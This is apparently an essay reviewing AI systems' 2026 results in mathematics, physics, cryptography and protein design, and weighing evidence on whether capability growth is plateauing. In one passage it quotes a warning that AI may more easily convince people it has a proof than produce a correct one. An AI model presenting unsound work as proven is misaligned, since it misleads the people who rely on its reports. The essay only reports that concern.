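In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well five AI agents answer expert questions in theoretical physics, using 50 unpublished problems collected from researchers. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems because the solver applies known techniques to a new case. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole gives up information, in a four-dimensional model universe. The solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they break down. This took one of the researchers who wrote the five-dimensional paper about a day.

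OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of $2.33, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions. No agent solved the problem Astra missed, which required finding the equation that produces a given curve. Without internet access, Astra and Opus each solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, so the models must have memorised a great deal of it.

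Each agent had only one run on 50 problems, so Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 89%. Even that would be remarkable, because the problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. On such calculations, the best agents roughly match the leading specialist in each area and cover far more areas than any one person.

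Models score lower on other tests. In *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they had to work out what would follow if the theoretical assumptions behind known results were changed. Without outside sources, five models fully solved between 19% and 74% of 43 such problems. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained. Some of the difference from TheoPhysEval may come from the marking, because PHYRD marks each part of a problem while TheoPhysEval checks only the final answer. Marking can also make models look worse than they are. Physicists re-graded leading benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and found faulty evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

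### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that nobody could improve on it substantially. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

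Erdős's arrangement is also a grid, but with a carefully chosen spacing. If two grid points are a steps apart in one direction and b in the other, the distance between them is √(a² + b²) steps. Some numbers equal a² + b² for many pairs of whole numbers a and b. Counting signs and order, there are 8 such pairs for 5, 16 for 65 (5 × 13) and 32 for 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17). Shrinking the grid until √1,105 steps equal one unit gives every point far from the edge 32 neighbours at unit distance.

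Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. It also increases the distance measured in grid steps, so the grid needs many more points to contain it. The number of pairs therefore grows as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős believed the exponent would fall towards 1 with any arrangement.

The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many richer systems of this kind, called algebraic number fields. Each has a degree, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers and higher for more complicated systems. Erdős had used more and more primes in a fixed number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used systems of ever higher degree. In suitable systems, a fixed prime splits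 into more factors as the degree rises, and each factor provides another choice, so the number of unit-length steps multiplies.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof. With f for half the degree, the arrangement has at most A^f points and, apart from a factor of 2, at least B^f pairs at unit distance. A and B don't depend on f, and B is larger than A. Therefore

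pairs ≥ points^(log B / log A)

and the exponent stays above 1 by the same margin however many points there are. The margin is small. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that it can be 0.014, which for 10^100 points multiplies the number of pairs by only about 25. But that factor keeps growing, which is enough to refute Erdős.

Number theorists already knew how to build the number systems the proof needs, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. The model connected them with a question about points in a plane, let the degree grow, and worked out the details. Sawin explains that experts had missed this because the method only gives Erdős's result again in any single number system, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, had looked for a counterexample with systems of limited degree.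 He had thought of letting the degree grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

The model found a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for nearly 80 years, though they had mostly been trying to prove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, thinks they would have found one if someone had brought them together to look for it, but nobody had a reason to. The result is therefore better evidence that the model surpassed mathematicians' past work than that it exceeded their abilities.

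OpenAI's success doesn't seem to have been a fluke. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the problem offline for 15 rounds and arrived at the same central design. The agents' developers chose the problem after OpenAI's success, however, so they knew it was worth trying.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things. In the *Remarks* he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

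2^k + t

because a solver without hints could try all 2^k possible sequences. Here a few hints would go a long way: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and let the degree grow while the primes stay small. Gowers guessed that AI was still limited to proofs with short hint sequences, but he saw no good reason to expect that limit to last even two years. On his measure, a thousand times as much searching adds only about ten bits of hints, so models that go far beyond the limit must be getting better at guessing where to look.

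### VP ≠ VNP

In November, AI systems proved that a certain kind of efficient calculation is impossible, which no single example can show. Gowers had been relieved that AI had not yet produced a result of this kind.

The result concerns two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table with n rows, both functions add up the same n! products, except that the determinant puts a minus sign on half of them. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of that table in several thousand operations. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2^n steps, which is more than a million for 20 rows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists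 for the permanent.

Valiant's class VP contains the polynomials that one can compute with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. VNP contains sums of exponentially many of them. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so the two classes differ exactly if the permanent lies outside VP. *Computational Complexity*, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). With logarithms to base 2, the number of operations for the permanent is at least

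2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent on the right grows without limit and so eventually exceeds any fixed power. It grows very slowly. If c were 1, it would reach 3 for a table with 2^27 rows and 10 for one with 2^1000. The true cost of the permanent may be much higher, as nobody knows a method that comes close to this bound.

Anthropic's proof adapts the asymptotic spectrum, a tool developed by the mathematician Volker Strassen, to divide the problem into two cases. It handles one case with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalization, an old method of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. The proof uses essentially none of the geometry from geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had spent years on and whose first goal was to separate the permanent from the determinant.

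Anthropic's model did nearly all the work. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it found the argument, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Its bound is slightly weaker, 5/4 instead of 4/3, but *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the techniques as similar.

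The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, whom 张 quotes from *New Scientist*, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. If he is right, Wood's argument about the unit distance problem doesn't apply here. Specialists had wanted to prove Valiant's conjecture since the 1970s, and they did not fail for lack of attention.

### The rest of the year in mathematics

In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Hours earlier, mathematicians had announced partial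 results that built on a programme Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In November, Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

The largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts, which solved 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript reduced the number of steps for multiplying two n × n matrices from about n^2.371 in August to about n^2.25. By the end of November, OpenAI had proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered this outcome.

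OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took about three hours of computing each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model therefore solved about 9% of the problems it tried, which human mathematicians had left open, some for decades.

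People still improve on the models' work. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs soon after OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. Models also help on projects that people lead. Aaronson mentions three computer scientists who published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. They credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and say their own part was to verify and simplify those ideas.

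### Cryptography and biology

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, then a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits, so breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

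Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, so the model and its human partner found something that the specialists had missed. It is less clear how much the model contributed, because a person took part throughout.

In biology, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code, a job that usually requires specialised software. In laboratory tests, the designs showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

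An 11% success rate is enough for many purposes. If each design had the same independent chance of working, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. But we can't tell from this rate whether the models are superhuman without comparing them with experts and specialised software on the same targets. Finding a protein that binds is also only an early step towards a drug. The work is useful and at an expert level but, unlike the mathematical results, it didn't solve a problem that had defeated the field.

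### Choosing problems

People chose nearly all the problems above, many of them decades ago. In the *Remarks*, Daniel Litt observes that AI has produced its best mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

Models already show some judgment in the choices they make while solving a problem. Arul Shankar read the working of the model that worked on the unit distance problem and found that most of it was a search for a counterexample, which nearly every expert thought did not exist. The model tried many ideas quickly, then identified the crucial one and pursued it methodically.

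Choosing the problem itself seems much harder for models. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new physics problems, the agents focused on details that a person might find uninteresting. The agents also had trouble replacing a problem they were stuck on with an easier one that was just as interesting, as researchers often do. The researchers stress that these are impressions they can't quantify.

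Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this kind of judgment in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

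Guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the models are clearly below 77%. The margin also means that the lower scores in November don't prove that judgment got worse. But they are evidence against the idea that judgment improves automatically as models get better at everything else, since Astra is among the strongest models on most other tests.

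A test like TASTE can show that a model has caught up with experts but not that it has surpassed them. A model with better taste than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and be right, and TASTE would mark those answers wrong. To recognise superhuman taste, people would have to fund the projects that models and experts recommend and wait to see which succeed.

### Whether checkable fields come first

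If models are strongest where a computer can check the result, they should reach superhuman expertise first in mathematics, later in experimental sciences, and last in fields where scholars can only judge each other's arguments. The table compares this prediction with the results.

| Work | How people check it | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Automatically, once the proof is in Lean | Solutions to hundreds of open problems |
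| Breaking a cipher | By analysis and by running the attack | An attack that two years of review had missed |
| Calculations in theoretical physics | Against a known answer | 49 of 50 right |
| Protein design | Laboratory test | About 11% of designs bound their targets |
| Choosing research projects | Experts' opinions now, outcomes years later | 60% agreement at best |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Other people's ratings | Worse than people in METR's tests |

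The order fits, but mathematics also needs no equipment, and nearly everything mathematicians know is available as text. Those advantages alone could have put it first.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the other fields. If text were what mattered, models should have become good at philosophy early, because it needs little more than reading and writing, and at protein design late, because it depends on laboratories. But general-purpose models already design proteins that work, while they score philosophical arguments worse than people do. TASTE also consists entirely of text. This evidence only modestly favours checkability, because the tests differ so much in difficulty.

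There is little comparable evidence from history or economics. Economics would be a good place to look, because some of its work is easy to check and some isn't. A computer can check theorists' proofs about markets and games, but economists who study whether a policy raised wages have to argue about which groups of workers make a fair comparison. If ease of checking matters most, models should surpass economists at proving theorems well before they surpass them at such arguments. Historians' work would divide similarly, since anyone can look up whether a letter contains a quoted sentence, but not whether the letter explains the outbreak of a war.

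Checkability explains less about AI's uneven results within a field. A computer can check a proof in any branch of mathematics, yet OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried. Litt wrote in May that AI had had minimal impact in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry. Many mathematicians in that area work on long programmes rather than separate problems, and he thinks its well-known problems seldom have a short, clever solution. Gowers's idea of hint length explains this unevenness better. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* likewise describes mathematicians studying what sets Erdős's questions apart, to work out how AI might change the rest of mathematics.

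How easily answers can be checked also affects how useful a model is. Suppose a model wrote persuasive answers to 4,000 open questions and 372 were right. In mathematics, a proof checker could pick out the 372. In history, readers would have to find the right answers, about one in eleven, by themselves. A model that was equally good at both subjects would therefore look much weaker, and be much less useful, in history. Wood warns that even in mathematics, it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

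### How skill could spread to other fields

Skill might carry over from one field to others by itself. A general-purpose model, not a system built for mathematics, solved the unit distance problem, and the models that designed proteins were also general-purpose. But protein designs can be tested fairly quickly. The November results on TASTE are more relevant to judgment, and they show no sign of transfer so far.

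Another route is to break scholarly work into pieces that a computer can check, and train models on those. A computer can often test whether a source exists, whether a statistical result can be reproduced from the data, and whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. This training would make a model a more careful scholar, but it would do less to teach the model which questions are worth writing a book about.

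Developers could also show a model the state of a field in, say, 1990, ask it to rank the open questions, and reward it for choosing those that later proved fruitful. This would work only if the model didn't already know what happened next, and TheoPhysEval suggests that current models have memorised much of the physics literature. Developers would therefore have to train a new model on older text alone, and there is much less of it. The reward would also be biased towards the questions researchers happened to pursue, since a good question that everyone ignored would look like a bad one.

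Models may not need good judgment about which problems to work on if attempts are quick and cheap. If a model can work on a problem for three hours, OpenAI can try thousands of problems and keep the successes. A biologist whose experiments take a year each can't do that. Poor judgment in choosing problems will therefore hold AI back most in fields where results take a long time to check.

### What a decade would have to add

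The best models already answer expert questions in theoretical physics better than the average specialist, and no single physicist matches their range. To reach superhuman expertise across academic fields within ten years, models would have to meet the same standard in fields without agreed answers and stop making the conceptual errors that Zhang and colleagues still found.

AI has solved hundreds of posed mathematics problems that the whole field had left unsolved, but it failed on more than 90% of those it was given. To reach superhuman expertise across academic fields within a decade, it would have to solve the rest and also succeed in sciences where each attempt is expensive. As with Epoch AI's collection of tasks, the success rate may understate progress because solved problems are removed from the list.

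Models are still worse than the ordinary expert at choosing problems. They score 60% on TASTE and would need 77% just to match that expert. Showing that AI had become superhuman at this would take years of results from projects that models had chosen, so the evidence might arrive only towards the end of the decade, even if the ability came early.

No AI system has yet built a theory that reorganised a field. Bloom thinks mathematicians learned something about the reach of number theory from the unit distance counterexample, but that it provided none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. He and Gowers compare it with the work of two human mathematicians, Larry Guth and Nets Katz, who nearly solved a related problem of Erdős's by introducing methods that, Gowers notes, led to the solution of many others. The proof of VP ≠ VNP may come closer to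 this standard, since Gur sees powerful new tools in it, but it will take time to find out what else they can be used for.

A harder test would be P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow believes the answer is no, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he predicts that neither people nor machines will prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach. VP ≠ VNP doesn't provide one, because it concerns only calculations made of additions and multiplications, which may be much weaker than ordinary programs.

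One reader replied that people could have made the same objection to Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. A proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually proved the conjecture with techniques that Kepler's contemporaries didn't have. The reader argued that if AI can soon do centuries' worth of research in months, Fortnow would have to be confident that people would fail for centuries.

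In June, Fortnow described a "huge chasm" between Erdős's problems and the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems (Computational Complexity, 2026), and AI crossed it in three months. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except for P versus NP. Aaronson, a fellow complexity theorist, won't guess whether the proof will come next week or in a year.

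Gowers expects AI to soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. If he is right, a new theory will still take longer to recognise than a new proof. A computer can check a proof as soon as a model has written it, but a theory reorganises a field only after other researchers have used it to solve their own problems.

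## Telling an early stage from a plateau

Models may go on from proving theorems to building theories, or their progress may plateau before they get there. A plateau is a lasting slowdown in capability gains while money, computing power and effort keep rising. The main measures of capability were still rising in December 2026, which fits both possibilities.

The condition about money and effort matters because progress can slow for reasons unrelated to the method. Carlini compares AI with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, then halved within about five years, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. AI companies could also slow down on purpose. According to Kaplan, Pachocki has proposed that each lab set limits on pretraining loss and cross them only once it can understand and monitor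 its models well enough. The labs' loss curves would then flatten before reaching a technical limit. Their models might still improve because, as Lorica notes, such limits would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning.

### Why a rising curve can't settle the question

A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, grows at the rate r(1 − L/K), where L is the present level, K the ceiling and r the growth rate at the start, so it looks exponential far below its ceiling. If the level doubles every four months at first, its doubling time at any later point is 4 / (1 − L/K) months. The table applies this to the time horizon, with an assumed ceiling of 200 hours. That would put the best models of late 2026, at about 40 hours, a fifth of the way up. The last column shows an exponential that passes through the same 40 hours and never slows.

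| Share of ceiling | Doubling time | Time from the 20% mark | Horizon on the S-curve | Horizon on the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 months | 5 months before | 20 hours | 18 hours |
| 20% | 5 months | – | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 50% | 8 months | 8 months after | 100 hours | 160 hours |
| 80% | 20 months | 16 months after | 160 hours | 640 hours |
| 90% | 40 months | 21 months after | 180 hours | 1,440 hours |

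At 10% of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened by less than two weeks, and at 20% by a month. Yet the midpoint comes only eight months after the 20% mark. The ratio of the level reached to the distance left, L/(K − L), doubles every four months throughout, so it rises from 1:4 at the 20% mark to 1:1 at the midpoint in two doublings.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated from METR's data that models' time horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. An estimate that can be wrong by a fifth can't distinguish a doubling time of 4 months from one of 4.4, and can hardly distinguish 4 from 5. The estimate is also an average over many models, whereas evidence of a recent slowdown has to come from the last few, whose horizons are the least certain.

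METR (2026) estimates that a model's measured horizon is usually uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With errors that large, the S-curve's horizon of 100 hours at the midpoint could be mistaken for the 160 hours that the exponential predicts. The slowdown would be obvious only once the horizon reached around 80% of the ceiling, when the exponential would predict four times the actual horizon.

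Moss also fitted four kinds of curve to the data: a steady exponential, two curves that speed up and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The steady exponential reaches a horizon of one working month in September 2028, and the fastest curve reaches it in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reaches it.

Horizons could also rise sharply without much new ability. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into shorter pieces. An agent that had mastered two-week tasks might therefore complete far longer projects just by planning and keeping records. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR wrote in January that human-level AI would arguably have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually outpace any exponential.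 In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about how strongly growth accelerates in this way can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Several S-curves in a row

A long exponential can consist of several S-curves. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of airspeed records, which three or four generations of technology raised. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

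Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply this idea to LLMs. In their model, the time horizon is

h = c · b · (1 + g · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is what reasoning training adds, and c and g are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the terms multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing after the base model has levelled off. Ge and colleagues fitted the curves and put the midpoint of the base curve in November 2024 and the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026. They therefore expected the total to level off soon afterwards unless there was another breakthrough.

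Suppose each new technique raises the horizon 16-fold over 16 months and then adds nothing more. As long as a new technique arrives every 16 months, the horizon doubles every four months. If one is late, growth stops, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier curve.

Much then depends on how quickly researchers come up with new techniques. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) examines 36 years of computer science and three breakthroughs: the image-recognition network AlexNet, the transformer and LLMs. Each raised the number of active ideas that the field could sustain, but each successive wave of ideas levelled off sooner and then shrank more sharply. If model capabilities followed the same pattern, labs would need new techniques at ever shorter intervals. However, the study counts research ideas, not what models can do, and it has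 too little data on the LLM wave for a firm conclusion.

### Observations that would distinguish them

It is more informative to measure things that should look different now, before the curve bends. The table lists six.

| Measurement | Expected at an early stage | Expected near a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling of computing power | Steady or rising | Shrinks with each doubling |
| Scores on newly written tasks | Rise about as fast as on older tests | Lag behind scores on older tests |
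| Judgment tasks | Follow verifiable tasks after a delay | Stay flat while verifiable tasks improve |
| Gap between tests and daily work | Stays the same or narrows | Widens because daily work stalls |
| Learning on the job | Agents improve with experience | Agents start afresh, apart from their notes |
| Human correction | Fewer minutes per finished job | As many minutes as before |

Measuring gains against computing power, as Raschka wanted for OpenAI's pretraining loss, helps to separate better methods from bigger computing budgets. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up after a delay, its sudden improvement might look much closer to a normal rate of improvement on that measure.

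The cost of running models needs the same check. A reader of *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested comparing how quickly horizons and costs double. If horizons double every four months and the cost of an attempt doubles every three, then after a year tasks are 8 times as long but cost 16 times as much. Each hour of human work that the model replaces then costs twice as much, and companies would stop paying once it cost more than a person. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, although the company's redactions make this hard to check.

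Newly written tasks are useful because scores on old tests can mislead in two ways. A score can level off because the test has run out of hard tasks. Cotra notes that METR's collection had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A score can also rise because labs train on similar tasks, and METR thinks it is hard to write automatically graded tasks that are more realistic than the labs' own training environments. New tasks are also biased, because designers mostly choose ones they expect models to master within a year or two.

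Fithian and Nguyen suggest plotting models' success rates on tasks of one fixed length, such as 4 or 16 hours, against the models' release dates. A plateau in ability should slow the rise in success rates at several lengths at once, whereas a badly chosen batch of new tasks would distort the results only at the lengths it covers.

Progress also has to spread to areas where models are weak. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That puts computer use five to seven doublings behind software, or about two years if it improves as fast as programming, with horizons doubling every four months.

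The early evidence on judgment is mixed. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts at judging experiments, and expresses this skill as a multiplier on the computing power available for research. The multiplier has grown with models' ECI scores, with a break in the trend at GPT-5.2. The TASTE results are less encouraging, because the newest models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals. Judging experiments may be closer to a verifiable task, because the outcome is known soon afterwards.

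A widening gap between tests and daily work would not by itself prove a plateau. The 50% horizon in OpenAI's daily work has been doubling about every five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tests. If both rates continued, the gap would nearly double each year, but agents would still handle daily tasks about five times as long each year. Near a plateau, the horizon in daily work would grow much more slowly.

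To test for learning on the job, a company could give an agent fifty similar jobs, then compare it with a new copy that has the first agent's notes. If the experienced agent does better, it has learned something the notes don't contain.

Counting interventions doesn't fully measure how much human correction an agent needs. METR warns that an agent needing half as many interventions may fail in more complex ways, so each one takes longer. Five corrections of 15 minutes, for example, take 15 minutes more in total than ten corrections of 6 minutes. A better measure is the total human time per finished job, including time spent writing instructions, waiting and checking. Collecting it requires detailed records, such as screen recordings.

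People can explain away almost any result afterwards, so Carlini advises sceptics to choose a specific limit now and admit they were wrong if a model passes it. Around 2021 he was confident that predicting the next word could never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. In March 2025 he said that more models like GPT-4.5, which cost far more than GPT-4 and was only slightly better on most benchmarks, would be a warning sign of a plateau.

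### How far one result should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if a plateau is near, divided by its probability if AI is at an early stage.

Take a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that a plateau is near. This is close to the 22% chance that Astral Codex Ten gets from Lindy's Law for the trend since 2019 ending within two years. Now suppose METR's next estimate of the doubling time is five months. In the logistic example, the true value would still be about four months at an early stage and would be five at 20% of the ceiling. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 months, a fifth of the original four, the likelihood ratio is

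exp((5 − 4)² / (2 × 0.8²)) ≈ 2.2

The reader's odds of a plateau rise from 1:4 to 2.2:4, or from a probability of 20% to 35%. An estimate of four months would have lowered the probability to 10%.

Even this shift in probability is too large if METR has altered its tasks in the meantime. The last time METR changed its task collection, the doubling time since 2023 shifted by about a month, as much as the difference the reader is trying to detect. To go from 20% to 95%, the reader would need a combined likelihood ratio of 76, or six independent results of this strength. Six coding benchmarks run on the same model would be much weaker evidence, because their results rise and fall together.

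Some observations are stronger evidence in one direction than the other. Suppose real learning on the job has a 30% chance of appearing within two years if we are at an early stage, but only a 3% chance if we are near a plateau. A reader who starts with a 20% probability of a plateau would lower it to about 2% if such learning appears, but raise it only to 26% if it doesn't.

### The plateau that people saw in GPT-5

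OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people saw it as a sign that progress was levelling off. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, less than twice that of o3, which had come out four months earlier. The improvement over GPT-4 was very large, but people were comparing GPT-5 with o3 and with their high expectations.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Models had not reached the eight-hour time horizon he had thought possible by the time he wrote, although horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days.

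The first change has a likelihood ratio of 0.53 and the second 0.82. Greenblatt therefore gave more than half a year of evidence about as much weight as the single estimate in the example above. The evidence still moved him in the wrong direction on the pace of progress, which later sped up. But a moderate change is easy to reverse. Evidence with a ratio of 1.9 would bring him back to 25%, whereas someone who had dropped to 1% would need a ratio of 33 to get there.

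People who saw a plateau had noticed a real stall, but it was in one stage of training at one company, and they mistook it for a limit of LLMs in general. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5 didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and OpenAI's figures later showed that the company's pretraining loss had hardly changed for almost three years.

In October 2025, *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) listed five of the year's disappointments: GPT-5, research on how reasoning models fail outside their training data, Sutton's agreement with Marcus's critique, Karpathy's ten-year estimate, and criticism by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of exaggerated claims about OpenAI's results in mathematics. Three of the five are statements by well-known people. By December, Karpathy was leaving most of his coding to agents, and the following May an OpenAI model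 disproved Erdős's conjecture. The list was poor evidence of a plateau. Marcus's broader claim, that LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI, doesn't depend on the list and remains open.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint was in June 2025. The best models then had horizons of about two hours, so the curve should have levelled off at twice that, about four hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which also came out in February 2026.

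The S-curve had matched the earlier data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons rather than their logarithms, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determined the fit. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Astral Codex Ten likens their forecast to official projections of solar power, which repeatedly showed growth about to level off.

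Claims of a plateau have continued. Constantin (2026), in the *Stanford AI100 report*, described a Stanford study on 10 November that concluded scaling is hitting limits. Twelve days later, OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining loss was falling faster than before.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was too low in January and too high in March. On 14 January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and far below her March guess. The year isn't quite over, and METR's newer tasks are more open-ended, which may have lowered the figure. But she had raised her estimate fourfold largely because of one model with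 a very uncertain horizon.

The table compares these forecasts of the 50% horizon with METR's measurements. The table's figure for Greenblatt's second forecast extrapolates from the 170-day doubling time he expected after GPT-5, and is a range to allow for METR's change of tasks.

| Forecast | Horizon forecast | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025, for August 2025 | 8 hours, as a plausible outcome | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high |
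| Greenblatt, August 2025, for September 2026 | 11–18 hours | About 40 hours | 1.2–1.8 too low |
| Cotra, January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours so far | 0.7 too low |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026, ceiling | About 4 hours | About 40 hours so far | 3.3 too low |
| Cotra, March 2026, for the end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours so far | At least 1.3 too high |

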